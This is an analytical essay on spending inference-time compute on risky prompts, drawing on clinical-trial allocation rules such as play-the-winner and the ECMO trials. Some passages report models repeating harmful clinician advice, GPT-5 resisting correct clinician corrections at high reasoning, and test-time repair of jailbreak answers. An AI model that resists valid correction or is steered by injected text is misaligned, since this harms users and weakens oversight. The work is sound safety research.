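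Another option is to rely less on the top score. Huang and colleagues propose a method that ignores answers below a calculated threshold and picks among the rest at random, with probability proportional to how far each score exceeds the threshold. This way, one very high score can't decide the result alone, and the method's guarantee does not weaken as more answers are drawn. Wachi and colleagues tested a version that did better than best-of-N with Beaver but worse with Skywork, where 8.7% of its choices were unsafe, compared with 6.8% for best-of-N. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) offers another variant that provably prevents this decline, but says it may be too cautious in practice.

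### Reasoning effort and majority votes in medicine

Tests of mistaken medical advice are more relevant to the dose question, because it is not an attack. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 variants of eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 61 published hospital cases. Each model received a case with notes from a fictional clinician who had missed the diagnosis and recommended some harmful next steps. Expert clinicians had rated the harm of each step. The researchers ran every case 20 times and recorded which harmful steps the model repeated.

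More reasoning helped GPT-5. Seeing the notes raised its overlap with the harmful steps by 15.5 percentage points without reasoning, but by only 4.5 to 6.5 points with it. Reasoning did not help consistently across model families. It also made GPT-5 less responsive to correction. When GPT-5 had the wrong diagnosis and a clinician argued for the right one, it changed its diagnosis 86.4% of the time without reasoning, but only 26.3% at a high reasoning setting. A user who correctly points out a mistake may therefore have more trouble getting it fixed.

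Repeated sampling had a more consistent effect. Lopez and colleagues kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the 20 runs.

| Harm rating | Harmful steps repeated in at least one run | Repeated in more than half |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The same filter kept 73.1% of the helpful steps an expert had recommended and removed 20.5%. These figures overstate the advantage over a single answer, because the middle column counts a harmful step in full even if it appears in only one run out of 20, and a user who asked once would probably not see it.

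A majority vote also protects only against errors that the model makes less than half the time. If runs are independent and a harmful step has a 10% chance of appearing in each, a vote over 20 runs almost always removes it. If the chance is 60%, the vote keeps it 76% of the time, which is worse than a single run. Even after filtering, GPT-4o repeated 29.6% of the steps rated as potentially fatal. Training on majority votes carries a similar risk. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that when the data included harmful prompts, this training made safe models safer and vulnerable ones more harmful.

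If 99% of answers overlook the mother's kidney function, a vote will select an answer that overlooks it, while best-of-N can still find the rare safe answer if the reward model scores it highest. A vote is the better choice when most answers are safe but a few dangerous ones sound impressive.

### Using compute to repair a harmful answer

*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) describes a method that uses extra compute only after a model has produced a suspect answer. A model converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers. The method leaves the prompt's words unchanged but makes small random changes to these numbers, generates new answers and scores their harm with OpenAI's moderation service. It then adjusts the numbers in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats this until the score falls below 0.1, up to ten times. The table shows results for 2,000 harmful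 prompts from WildJailbreak.

| Model | Flagged answers before | Flagged answers after | Average seconds per treated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17 | 0 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 165 | 0 | 28.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 218 | 0 | 12.2 |
| Phi-3.5 (4B) | 126 | 0 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 3 (1B) | 278 | 59 | 21.1 |

With Llama 3.1, only 218 of the 2,000 prompts needed the procedure. The operator doesn't have to predict which prompts are dangerous, because the model's first answers show which ones should get extra compute. The method worked least well on Gemma 3, and Saglam and Kalogerias conclude that it amplifies a model's safety training but can't fully replace it.

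The zeros are weak evidence of safety because the same moderation service guided the search and scored the result. Any harmful answer the service missed would count as safe. The service checks for content such as harassment, self-harm and violence, so a politely worded answer with the wrong dose would probably get a low harm score and stay unchanged.

### Which risks justify extra compute

The best evidence that longer reasoning improves safety is for prompt injection, when the model's instructions specify which text it should obey. An operator can reasonably allow more reasoning for an assistant that reads untrusted web pages or email. If the assistant can also send messages or change files, separate software should check each action, because a longer chain of reasoning gives an attacker more chances to trigger an action.

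For harmful requests, the gain from longer reasoning is often close to zero, so harm times gain is also close to zero, even when the harm weight is large. When a request clearly breaks a rule, a refusal is safer and needs very little compute. A search guided by a tested safety score can be a backup for attacks that get past the refusal. Ambiguous requests are harder, and Zaremba and colleagues note that even human evaluators often disagree about them. Human review helps with these requests only if the reviewer has a clearer policy than the model or can ask what the user intends.

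For medical questions, a vote over several answers is worth its compute if the model makes only occasional errors. If the model usually overlooks kidney function, the operator needs a better model or a pharmacist's review. Agreement among the answers can't distinguish these cases, because a model may be consistently wrong. The operator therefore has to test the model on questions with known answers.

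Changing a prompt's wording sometimes works as well as adding compute. Lopez and colleagues told GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash that the clinician was inexperienced or unsure. Before the change, the models repeated 24.2% of moderately harmful steps and 7.7% of severe ones in more than half of runs. Those shares fell to 1.2% and 0.5%. The change was less reliable at preventing occasional errors. GPT-5 still repeated between 39% and 48% of the severe steps in at least one of its 20 runs, compared with 48% before.

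## How clinical trials trade precise results against patients' outcomes

Extra compute helps on some prompts and not on others, and an operator often has to guess from a few early results which prompts will benefit. Doctors who run clinical trials face a similar problem. They learn most about two treatments when enough patients receive each one, but every patient would do best on the better treatment. Response-adaptive rules use the results so far to decide which treatment each patient gets, and they differ in how much precision they give up to improve patients' outcomes.

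### Three ways to let results guide allocation

Under Thompson's rule, the chance that the next patient receives a treatment equals the probability, given the results so far, that this treatment is the better one. Suppose doctors know nothing about treatments A and B, so that every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely for each. The first patient has a 50% chance of receiving A. If that patient receives A and recovers, the probability that A is better rises to 2/3. If the second patient receives B and does not recover, it becomes

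∫₀¹ 2x [1 − (1 − x)²] dx = 5/6.

Here x is a possible success rate for A, 2x is its probability density after one recovery, and the bracket is the chance, after one failure, that B's rate is lower than x.

Play-the-winner, which Herbert Robbins proposed in 1952 and Marvin Zelen in 1969, needs no probabilities. After a success, the next patient gets the same treatment, and after a failure, the next patient gets the other one. If treatment A succeeds 90% of the time and B 70%, average runs last 10 patients on A and 3.3 on B, so in the long run 75% of patients receive A.

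The drawback is that any doctor who knows the last result also knows the next treatment, and could delay a patient's entry into the trial or bring it forward. Wei and Durham's 1978 randomized version makes the next treatment unpredictable, and *Statistical Inference with Data-Dependent Treatment Allocation Rules* describes it as less vulnerable to experimental bias than other adaptive designs. Robertson and colleagues explain it using an urn that starts with, say, one ball for each treatment. For each patient, someone draws a ball, gives that treatment and puts the ball back. A success adds a ball for the same treatment, and a failure adds one for the other treatment. The long-run share of patients on A is again 75%.

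The table compares the two randomized rules on the same results.

| Results so far | Chance of A next, Thompson's rule | Chance of A next, randomized play-the-winner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One recovery on A | 67% | 67% |
| One recovery on A, one failure on B | 83% | 75% |
| Two recoveries on A, one failure on B | 90% | 80% |
| One recovery and one failure on A, one failure on B | 70% | 60% |

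Thompson's rule reaches a 90% probability of assigning one treatment after only three patients. A common way to slow this shift is to take the square roots of the two treatments' probabilities and rescale them to add up to one, which turns 90% into 75%.

### What the most precise allocation costs patients

Statisticians have also derived allocations that are optimal for a stated goal. If the goal is precision, the answer can be bad for patients. Suppose again that A succeeds in 90% of patients and B in 70%, and that N_A patients receive A and N_B receive B. The variance of the estimated difference between the two success rates, which measures how far chance could throw the estimate off, is

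0.9 × 0.1/N_A + 0.7 × 0.3/N_B = 0.09/N_A + 0.21/N_B.

Adding one patient to A lowers the variance by about 0.09/N_A², and adding one to B lowers it by about 0.21/N_B². The variance is lowest when these two reductions are equal, because otherwise moving a patient from one treatment to the other would lower it further. So N_A and N_B are in the ratio √0.09 to √0.21, or 0.30 to 0.46, and A gets 39.6% of the patients. This split, called Neyman allocation, sends about 60% of patients to B, which fails three times as often as A.

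This is because results are least predictable when the success rate is near 50%, and B's 70% is nearer than A's 90%. Robertson and colleagues point out that Neyman allocation assigns more patients to the worse treatment whenever the two success rates add up to more than 100%. With rates of 30% and 10%, it would assign 60% of patients to the better treatment, so the allocation chosen for precision would also serve patients' interests.

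In 2001, William Rosenberger and four co-authors proposed a different goal, which is to minimise the expected number of failures for a fixed variance. Statisticians call the result RSIHR, after the authors' initials. Each patient on A adds 0.1 expected failures and each patient on B adds 0.3, so the reduction in variance per expected failure has to be equal for both treatments:

0.09/(0.1 × N_A²) = 0.21/(0.3 × N_B²), or 0.9/N_A² = 0.7/N_B².

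The number of patients on each treatment is therefore proportional to the square root of its success rate, so A gets 0.949/(0.949 + 0.837), or 53.1% of the patients. RSIHR always gives the better treatment the larger share.

The next table applies the long-run shares to a trial of 200 patients. The last two columns show how many patients each trial would need to match the precision of equal allocation, and for how many of them treatment would fail.

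| Allocation | Share on the better treatment | Expected failures among 200 patients | Patients needed for equal precision | Expected failures in a trial of that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman | 40% | 44.2 | 192 | 42.3 |
| Equal | 50% | 40.0 | 200 | 40.0 |
| RSIHR | 53% | 38.7 | 206 | 39.9 |
| Play-the-winner | 75% | 30.0 | 320 | 48.0 |

At these success rates, RSIHR barely improves on equal allocation. Play-the-winner prevents ten failures among 200 patients but compares the treatments much less precisely. Extending the trial to 320 patients restores the precision. Three-quarters of the 120 extra patients get the better treatment, so the extension isn't necessarily bad for them. If B is the standard treatment, the harm from extending the trial falls mostly on patients elsewhere, who keep receiving B until the trial ends.

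These calculations assume that the success rates are known, but researchers running a real trial must estimate them as it goes. Robertson and colleagues simulated such trials with success rates of 25% and 35%. Out of 200 patients, equal allocation produced 60 successes on average, two designs that aim for the RSIHR split produced 61, and Thompson's rule produced 65. Giving everyone the better treatment would have produced 70. The average for Thompson's rule includes some trials in which most patients received the worse treatment.

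Neyman allocation shows where another observation would be most informative, which may not be where it would help anyone. An operator can make the same mistake with prompts by using VarBoN, which applies the Neyman ratio by dividing spare draws in proportion to the standard deviation of each prompt's scores. Suppose an acceptable answer scores 1 and any other answer scores 0, and the model succeeds on 50% of draws for the email and 1% for the dose question. The standard deviations are then 0.50 for the email and 0.10 for the dose question, whose answers are almost all bad. If 240 draws were divided in that proportion, the email would get about 200, although ten would almost certainly produce an acceptable answer, and the dose question would get 40. The dose question would end without an acceptable answer 67% of the time, compared with 30% under equal division.

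All of these rules use a single kind of outcome. *Efficient response-adaptive randomization for multi-arm trials with prioritized composite endpoints* (Mukherjee, 2026) describes a method that uses several outcomes in order of importance, typically efficacy and then safety. The method compares pairs of patients who received different treatments. A treatment wins a pair if its patient did better on the most important outcome, and the next outcome breaks ties. With two treatments, A and B, one version assigns a fraction (1 + Δ)/2 of patients to A, where Δ is the fraction of pairs A wins minus the fraction it loses. If recovery were the only outcome, recovery rates of 90% for A and 70% for B would make Δ equal to 0.2, and 60% of patients would receive A.

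If patients' outcomes are compared on efficacy first, a safety problem affects allocation only when two patients tie on efficacy, so a treatment that works slightly better could keep gaining patients despite serious side effects. An operator who adapted this method to answers would probably want to compare safety first, so that a neater layout could never outweigh a wrong dose.

### The ECMO trials

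ECMO (extracorporeal membrane oxygenation) is a simplified heart-lung machine that pumps blood from a vein through a membrane that adds oxygen, then returns it to the body so that failing lungs can rest. Doctors at the University of Michigan had used it on newborns who seemed certain to die, and many had survived. In *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985) then compared ECMO with conventional care, which relied on ventilators and drugs. They expected at least 80% of eligible infants to die on conventional care and did not want to assign half the infants to it just to keep the groups equal.

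They chose randomized play-the-winner and started with one ball for each treatment. Once they had added ten balls of one kind, they would stop drawing and use only that treatment. The first infant received ECMO and survived. The second received conventional care and died, which made the odds three to one in favour of ECMO. The next eight draws were all for ECMO, and all eight infants survived. That brought the number of added ECMO balls to ten, so the doctors gave two more infants ECMO without a draw, and both survived.

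All 11 patients treated with ECMO left hospital alive, and the one patient given conventional care died. Three of the 11 died later, two from complications of conditions they were born with and one after a brain haemorrhage that occurred during ECMO.

Such a lopsided allocation could easily arise by chance. If every infant survived on ECMO and died on conventional care, every outcome would add an ECMO ball, and the chance that at most one of the first ten infants received conventional care would be 36%. Bartlett and colleagues later wished they had started with two or three pairs of balls. Three pairs would have reduced that chance to 13%.

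Only one infant received conventional care, so the strength of the evidence was hard to judge. One approach is to assume that the treatments were equivalent, so that the same infant would have died on either, and calculate how often the draws would have put all 11 survivors on ECMO. The probability is 0.051, which is the sum of 1/26 for the infant who died being on conventional care and 1/78 for that infant being on ECMO too. The statistician L. J. Wei published the same figure in 1988. But this calculation treats the last two infants as if draws had chosen their treatment. For the ten infants whose treatment did come from a draw, the probability is 0.064.

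Equal allocation could have given much stronger evidence, but more infants could have died. Suppose six infants had received each treatment, and all six on conventional care had died while all six on ECMO had survived. That would have been five more deaths than in the actual trial. If the treatments were equivalent, the probability of that split would be 1 in 924.

Critics also objected that the infant on conventional care was the sickest in the trial, as Ware (1989) recounts in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*. Another hospital had reported that all 15 of its infants with the same lung condition survived on a modified form of conventional care. And because the trial had to end with one treatment selected as the better one, the new treatment would have been selected half the time even if the two were equally good.

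Bartlett and colleagues could reply that more than 90% of similar infants in their unit had died before it began using ECMO. In a comment published with Ware's paper, the statistician Donald Berry considered this kind of past evidence, together with the trial, enough to show that ECMO worked.

Ware and colleagues at two Harvard hospitals were not convinced. Their records from 1982 and 1983 showed that 11 of 13 infants with the severe form of the condition had died. They randomized infants in equal numbers until four had died on one of the treatments, then gave all later infants the other treatment. By then, four of ten infants had died on conventional care and none of nine had died on ECMO. The next 20 infants all received ECMO, and 19 survived.

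The death rate under conventional care was 40%, far below the 85% in the earlier records. Ten infants are too few to rule out luck. Ware also acknowledges that the 13 cases came from a search of the records for groups with high mortality, which would overstate the old death rate.

Ware calculated that, after the first 19 infants, there was only about a 1% probability that ECMO was the worse treatment, and found it hard to defend giving anyone else conventional care. The team had stopped randomizing, but four outside experts advised it to resume. In a *Rejoinder* (Ware, 1989) to the published comments, Ware notes that some critics thought no infant should have been randomized and others thought randomization had stopped too soon. Ware defended the trial by arguing that the scanty Michigan evidence should not decide the treatment of hundreds or thousands of future patients.

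A larger British trial, reported in *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996), removed most of the doubt. It enrolled 185 infants from 55 hospitals and randomly assigned each to go to an ECMO centre or stay on conventional care, without adjusting the odds of assignment as results came in. The steering committee stopped recruitment early because ECMO had a clear advantage.

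| Trial | Deaths on conventional care | Deaths on ECMO |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 1 of 1 | 0 of 11 |
| Harvard, while randomizing | 4 of 10 | 0 of 9 |
| Harvard, afterwards | no infants | 1 of 20 |
| UK | 54 of 92 | 30 of 93 |

The UK abstract reports 84 deaths, but its other totals add up to 83. One critic suggested that the ECMO centres may simply have provided better care. The investigators rejected this suggestion in *UK trial of policy of neonatal ECMO provides most reliable information* (Elbourne, Grant and colleagues, 1999). McNally, Bennett and colleagues (2006) found in *United Kingdom collaborative randomized trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* that, at age seven, increased disability had not offset the gain in survival.

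Elbourne, Field and Mugford (2002), in *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infants*, pooled the UK trial with the randomized infants from Michigan and Harvard and a trial of 28 infants in Syracuse. They estimated that ECMO reduced the risk of death before leaving hospital by 56%. Nearly all the weight in that estimate came from the UK trial, and they cautioned that trials stopped early can exaggerate a benefit.

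The UK trial produced a precise result, but about 24 fewer infants would have died if those on conventional care had died at the same rate as the ECMO group. An adaptive rule would have prevented only some of those deaths. At the observed death rates, assigning the 185 infants according to the long-run split under play-the-winner would have meant about seven fewer deaths, and the RSIHR split about three fewer.

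The Michigan trial reached the right conclusion but did not convince enough doctors, and the Harvard and UK trials later gave conventional care to 102 more infants, of whom 58 died. The urn explains only part of this, because any trial with 12 infants would have left questions about safety and long-term disability. But Macrae and Field (2016), in *Our study 20 years on*, argue that the poor quality of two early American trials held back the spread of ECMO beyond the United States. By contrast, *The Story of ECMO*, a later retrospective, describes the 1985 trial as the critical one. Robertson and colleagues report that few trials used response-adaptive randomization for the next 20 years, largely because of the controversy.

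### How the comparison applies to prompts

A prompt is mathematically like a treatment, and each sampled answer is like a patient. The ethical concern for patients, however, applies to the person who wrote the prompt or the person the answer affects.

A treatment in a trial has no interests, so it isn't harmed by receiving few patients. When the Michigan draws stopped selecting conventional care, the infants benefited. But a prompt comes from a person, such as someone asking about their mother's tablets, and that person may be harmed if the prompt stops receiving draws. A rule that looks humane in a trial can therefore do harm when an operator applies the same formula to prompts.

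Thompson's rule, for example, favours whatever has succeeded most often, which makes sense when every success is another patient's recovery. Applied directly to prompts, it would keep sending draws to the email because the model answers it well, even though a second acceptable version of it is worth very little. AdaBoN and Zuo and Zhu's method avoid this by taking account of the answers a prompt already has.

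A trial also exists to produce knowledge for future patients, so its result has to convince people who were not involved. An operator answering prompts doesn't need to test a hypothesis or convince anyone. They can act on evidence that the dose question needs more draws if doing so is likely to lead to better answers, even if that evidence isn't statistically significant. The operator has no reason to keep a prompt on a worse allocation just to measure the difference.

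When choosing between allocation rules, however, the operator does want knowledge for future users. Suppose the current rule leads to severe failures on 10% of dangerous prompts and a new rule would halve that. Detecting the difference with the usual 80% power takes about 430 dangerous prompts under each rule, or 860 in all. If only one dangerous prompt in 12 stayed on the current rule, as one infant in 12 received conventional care in Michigan, the test would need about 3,550 in all. Comparing the new rule with old failure rates instead would be risky, as the Harvard records illustrate, because those rates may come from a different mix of cases.

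An operator can run both rules on the same recorded prompts, whereas the ECMO doctors could never give the same infant both treatments. Experts can grade the answers before any user sees them, so nobody has to receive the worse answer for the sake of the comparison. This works for errors that a grader can recognise in the text, such as a wrong dose. The operator still has to study real users to find out whether they misread a correct answer or act on it unwisely.

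## Early estimates, bias and the minimum sample

Adaptive rules start changing the allocation when there are still few results, which causes two problems. Chance can make the worse treatment look better, so that more patients receive it. The final success rates can also be wrong on average, because a treatment that starts badly gets fewer patients who might improve its record. This bias can occur even when the allocation harms nobody.

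### How often the worse treatment gets more patients

*Statistical controversies in clinical research* (Thall, Fox and Wathen, 2015) simulated trials of up to 200 patients to see how often adaptive allocation backfires. The companion chapter, *Some Caveats for Outcome Adaptive Randomization in Clinical Trials* (Thall, Fox and Wathen, 2014), gives the full design and the figures below. In the main case, treatment A succeeds in 25% of patients and treatment B in 35%.

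They tested Thompson's rule and two tempered versions that Thall and Wathen had themselves suggested in 2007. One is the square-root version described earlier. The other starts close to equal allocation and reaches the square-root version at the 200th patient. If B has a 90% probability of being better, the next patient's chance of getting B under this version is 57% after 50 patients and 75% at the end. All three adaptive designs stopped as soon as one treatment had a 99% probability of being better. They compared these with two equal-allocation designs, one with the same stopping rule and one that checked the results only after 50, 100, 150 and 200 patients. They simulated each design 10,000 times.

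| Design | Average number of extra patients on B | Trials with over 20 more patients on A | Average overestimate of B's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's rule | 66 | 13.8% | 5.2 points |
| Square-root version | 37 | 6.9% | 5.8 points |
| Gradual version | 21 | 2.8% | 6.3 points |
| Equal, checked after every patient | 0 | 0% | 6.4 points |
| Equal, checked four times | 0 | 0% | 1.7 points |

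Thompson's rule does well on average but sometimes keeps assigning most patients to the worse treatment. If the first few patients on B, the better treatment, happen to do badly, most of the next patients receive A, and too few receive B to show that it is better. In the worst 2.5% of trials, at least 164 more patients received A than B. The higher figure of 43% cited in this debate comes from simulations in which both treatments succeeded 25% of the time, so neither group was worse off.

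The 2015 article also criticizes adaptive allocation for greatly overestimating the difference between treatments. The last column of the table does not support that, because equal allocation overestimated the difference just as much when researchers checked the results after every patient. Trials checked this often tend to stop when chance has made the difference look large. The chapter acknowledges that most of this bias comes from constant checking.

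Robertson and colleagues replied that the risk of a large imbalance depends on the rule. They simulated 200-patient trials with the same success rates, but without early stopping and with a wider range of rules.

| Rule | Trials with over 20 more patients on the worse treatment | Average successes |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson's rule | 13.7% | 65 |
| Forward-looking rule (two versions) | 10.0% and 11.1% | 66 |
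| Square-root version | 8.5% | 64 |
| Equal, by coin toss | 6.9% | 60 |
| Gradual version | 3.8% | 63 |
| Randomized play-the-winner | 1.1% | 61 |
| Two rules that aim for the RSIHR split | 0.3% or less | 61 |
| Equal, in balanced blocks | 0% | 60 |

The forward-looking rule also considers how the information from each result could help later patients. Several rules had almost no risk of a large imbalance, so Thall and colleagues' result does not apply to all adaptive allocation. But the safest adaptive rules added only about one success. The gradual version looks like a better compromise, with three more successes and a 3.8% risk.

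Comparing the adaptive rules with a coin toss makes them look somewhat better than they should, because researchers can avoid a coin toss's imbalances by randomizing in balanced blocks. In the published version of their review, Robertson and colleagues say blocks would suit larger trials best. They add that the risk of giving more patients the worse treatment is highest when the treatments differ little, which is when receiving the worse one matters least. In trials of 654 patients, large enough to detect the difference reliably, Thompson's rule produced 220 successes against 196 for equal allocation. In 4.2% of those trials, it assigned more patients to the worse treatment than to the better one, by a margin of more than a tenth of all patients in the trial.

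Viele (2019), of Berry Consultants, objects that Thall and colleagues tested a rule that starts adapting very early. *A historical note*, published in January 2026, prints an old letter with a related complaint about a 2011 simulation by Korn and Freidlin, which also tested only one adaptive rule. These objections are fair, but Thall and colleagues' warning about Thompson's rule in small trials still holds.

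### Why early bad luck stays in the estimate

Suppose a treatment works for half of patients. Doctors give it to two patients and stop using it if neither recovers. Otherwise, they give it to two more.

| Recoveries among the first two | Chance | Average final estimate under this rule | Average if two more patients always received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| One | 50% | 50% | 50% |
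| None | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Average over all cases | | 43.75% | 50% |

The rule corrects for early good luck but not for early bad luck. After two early recoveries, the next two patients lower the estimate from 100% to 75% on average. After two early failures, two more patients would raise it from 0% to 25% on average, but the doctors never treat them, so the estimate stays at 0%.

Bowden and Trippa (2015), in *Unbiased estimation for response adaptive clinical trials*, derive a formula for the size of this bias:

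bias = −Cov(n, p̂) / E(n).

Here n is the number of patients who receive the treatment, p̂ is its observed success rate, and the covariance measures how much they vary together. In the example, the covariance is 0.21875 and the average n is 3.5, so the bias is −0.0625. The bias is zero when n does not depend on the results. In simulations of randomized play-the-winner with 25 patients, Bowden and Trippa found that both treatments' observed success rates were too low, especially the worse treatment's, but the bias was generally small.

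Unlucky early samples can distort the estimate for a prompt in the same way. If the model answers the dose question acceptably on 20% of draws, all three pilot samples will fail 51% of the time. A rule that relies on the observed success rate would then estimate no gain from further draws and never make the draws that could correct the mistake. AdaBoN allocates its remaining draws only once, so it cannot later revise a poor estimate. Zuo and Zhu's basic method keeps drawing answers for every unsolved prompt, so a later draw can still succeed after the early ones fail. Lucky early samples are much less of a problem, because the prompt already has an acceptable answer, provided the operator can recognise it.

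Stopping at the first success biases the estimate upwards instead. If each draw succeeds half the time, the first draw succeeds in half of cases and gives an observed rate of 100%. A first success on the second draw gives 50%, and on the third 33%. The observed rate averages about 69%. Bowden and Trippa describe the same reversal in trials that recruit more patients after weak early results. An operator who used such averages to predict future gains would overestimate how easy the prompts are. For a group of equally difficult prompts, dividing total successes by total draws avoids the error.

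### How long a burn-in should last

The usual protection against early bad luck is a burn-in. *Informed Burn-In Decisions in RAR* (Pin, Baas and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found that 88% of trials with response-adaptive randomization used one. In Thall and colleagues' simulations, a burn-in of 20 patients lowered the risk of a large imbalance from 13.8% to 8.4% under Thompson's rule and from 2.8% to 2.4% under the gradual version. The burn-in barely changed the trials' ability to detect the better treatment, but it reduced the average number of extra patients who received that treatment.

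Earlier advice was to start with a burn-in of 20 to 30 patients on each treatment. Tang, Baas and colleagues (2025), in *A Burn-In(g) Question*, consider that too general, because the best length probably depends on the allocation rule, the type of outcome and the size of the trial. They calculated the effect of every possible burn-in length for Thompson's rule in trials of up to 240 patients. An intermediate length often gave the best patient outcomes and the most power to detect a difference. Longer burn-ins reduced the excess of false positives under commonly used tests but did not reliably keep the false-positive rate within the set limit. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend exact tests, which keep the rate within that limit whatever the true success rate.

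Pin and colleagues propose a formula for choosing the length. It uses the trial's size, how quickly the rule shifts patients, how far the final split is likely to be from the intended one, and how hard the treatments are to tell apart. They measure that last factor by

δ = |p₁ − p₀| / √(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)),

where p₀ and p₁ are the two success rates. Rates of 70% and 90% give a δ of 0.37, while 40% and 60% give 0.29. The gap is the same, but results are less predictable near 50%, so the second pair calls for a longer burn-in. The formula also limits the burn-in to a smaller share of larger trials, with at most 167 patients out of 200 but 500 out of 1,000. In simulations based on two real trials, the lengths it produced reduced false positives and estimation error while keeping most of the benefits of adapting.

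An operator's pilot samples serve as a burn-in for prompts, and harder prompts should get more of them. To keep the chance of missing every acceptable answer below 10%, the pilot needs 11 samples if 20% of answers are acceptable, 45 if 5% are, and 230 if 1% are. A pilot large enough for most emails could be far too small for a difficult question about dosage.

A long pilot is easier to justify than a long burn-in, though, because the operator can keep the good answers and discard the bad ones. *Designing and evaluating advanced adaptive randomised clinical trials* (Granholm, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example trial of up to 10,000 patients that first adapts after randomizing 700, a much smaller share than AdaBoN's 75%. But those patients are split among only three treatments, so each treatment still has a large sample.

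An operator can also avoid an estimate of zero by starting from a prior, an assumption about which success rates are likely. If every rate is equally likely at the start, after 90 failures the next draw has a 1 in 92 chance of success, or 1.1%. With the prior that Thall and colleagues used, which puts more weight on low rates, the chance is 0.27%. So when the pilot contains no safe answer, the estimated gain depends heavily on the prior. Changing the prior also lowered the share of the simulated trials in which Thompson's rule identified the better treatment, from 30% to 20%.

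### Limits on allocation and corrected estimates

Researchers can also restrict the allocation after the burn-in. Granholm and colleagues describe doing this by setting minimum and maximum probabilities for each treatment, or by softening the probabilities as the square-root version does. They warn that even a rule that improves the average result can do badly in the worst case, because it takes time to reverse a response to a chance result. For trials of two treatments, they favour equal allocation or fairly tight limits. Robertson and colleagues note that tighter limits also reduce the possible benefit to patients.

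Limits help with biased estimates because every treatment keeps receiving some patients. If, after two failures, the doctors in the earlier example still treated two more patients a quarter of the time, the bias would shrink from 6.3 to 4.7 percentage points. They could remove the remaining bias by counting each of those later patients four times, to make up for the three times out of four when they stop.

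This correction, called inverse probability weighting, is right on average but can give absurd results in a single trial. If the first two patients don't recover and the next two do, the estimate is 8/4, or 200%. Dividing 8 by the four patients' total weight of 10, rather than by 4, gives 80%. Bowden and Trippa found that this version left little or no bias and was about as accurate overall as the ordinary estimate.

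Researchers can test whether one treatment is better with the method used earlier for the Michigan ECMO trial. They hold the patients' results fixed and usually simulate the random allocation thousands of times. Robertson and colleagues report that these tests control false positives but can miss real differences more often than standard tests do.

Many evaluations of adaptive designs do not check for bias. Song, Williams and colleagues examined 36 studies in their systematic review, *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (November 2026). For each property, such as bias, they counted how many of the studies where it was relevant had measured it.

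| Property | Studies that measured it |
|---|---|
| Power to detect a difference | 26 of 32 |
| False-positive rate | 23 of 32 |
| Bias of the estimates | 8 of 35 |
| Whether confidence intervals contain the true value as often as they should | 5 of 12 |

Some of the studies changed the allocation, and others corrected the analysis, for example by weighting results. Song and colleagues recommend judging the two together. Research on inference-time compute could do the same, because AdaBoN's win rate shows whether its allocations beat equal division but not whether it underestimates the gain for some prompts.

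To correct such estimates, an operator has to allocate some draws at random. AdaBoN does not do this after the pilot, so a prompt that gets no more draws has no later results to weight. Reserving a few draws for randomly chosen prompts, and recording each prompt's chance of getting them, would provide the missing results with little compute.

### Choosing and scoring on the same results

Another bias arises when researchers use the same results to choose tasks and to judge the choice. Suppose each of 100 tasks has a 50% chance of success after an upgrade. A researcher upgrades every task once and picks 25 that succeeded. Those 25 tasks have a 100% success rate on the attempts used to pick them, but they would average 50% on new attempts.

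The software experiment by He and colleagues favoured the harm-times-gain rule because the rule used gains calculated from the same outcomes that determined its score. To measure the effect, they repeatedly split the systems at each level of compute into two halves. The rule reduced weighted loss by 33.8% relative to upgrading the hardest tasks when they chose and scored tasks on the same half, but by 27.2% when they chose on one half and scored on the other. They conclude that their harm-times-gain results are about 6 to 7 percentage points too favourable.

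That is a large part of the rule's apparent advantage over ranking by harm alone. On the full data, using the reference harm classes, harm times gain reduced the loss by 33.0% and harm alone by 23.3%. Subtracting 6.6 points from the first figure leaves an advantage of about 3 points instead of 10. With predicted harm, the same subtraction leaves about 2 points instead of 9. These figures are rough because each half contained only two systems per level, so the estimated gains are noisier than those from all four. Still, they suggest that an operator would benefit less from estimating marginal gain than the original results imply.

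### What harm estimates get wrong instead

A harm estimate based only on the prompt's text avoids these problems. Unlucky answers cannot lower it, and the outcomes used to score the rule don't influence the choice. But if the estimate is wrong, drawing more answers can't correct it. If the model rates a dose question as trivial because the user never mentions kidney disease, it will probably do so for everyone who words the question that way, whereas an unlucky pilot affects only some of those users.

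The choice of predictor can make a large difference. When He and colleagues replaced Qwen's harm predictions with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, success on the most severe tasks fell from 51.1% to 36.9%.

Clinical trials have a similar problem when allocation depends on patients' characteristics. Thall and colleagues describe a trial of two treatments for soft tissue sarcoma, a cancer, where staff often entered patients' details incorrectly. In one group of patients, the wrong data gave the combination treatment a 96% chance of selection, when the correct data would have given it 52%. In another group, the chance was 66% instead of 97%. The incorrect probabilities still favoured the better treatment, but only by luck. Thall and colleagues recommend that a second person check any data that affects allocation. For prompts, a second model could rate the harm, and the operator could act on the higher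 rating, though this would cause more false alarms.

Harm estimates can also look better than they are when the same model produces both the predictions and the labels used to score them, as Qwen did in the main software experiment. When He and colleagues weighted failures by GPT-4o's severity scores instead, the reduction in weighted loss relative to random choice fell from 9.3% to about 4.5%. On the separate set of database tasks, the reduction almost disappeared. GPT-4o's finer scale, 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 2, may explain some of the drop.

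## When the patients or the prompts change

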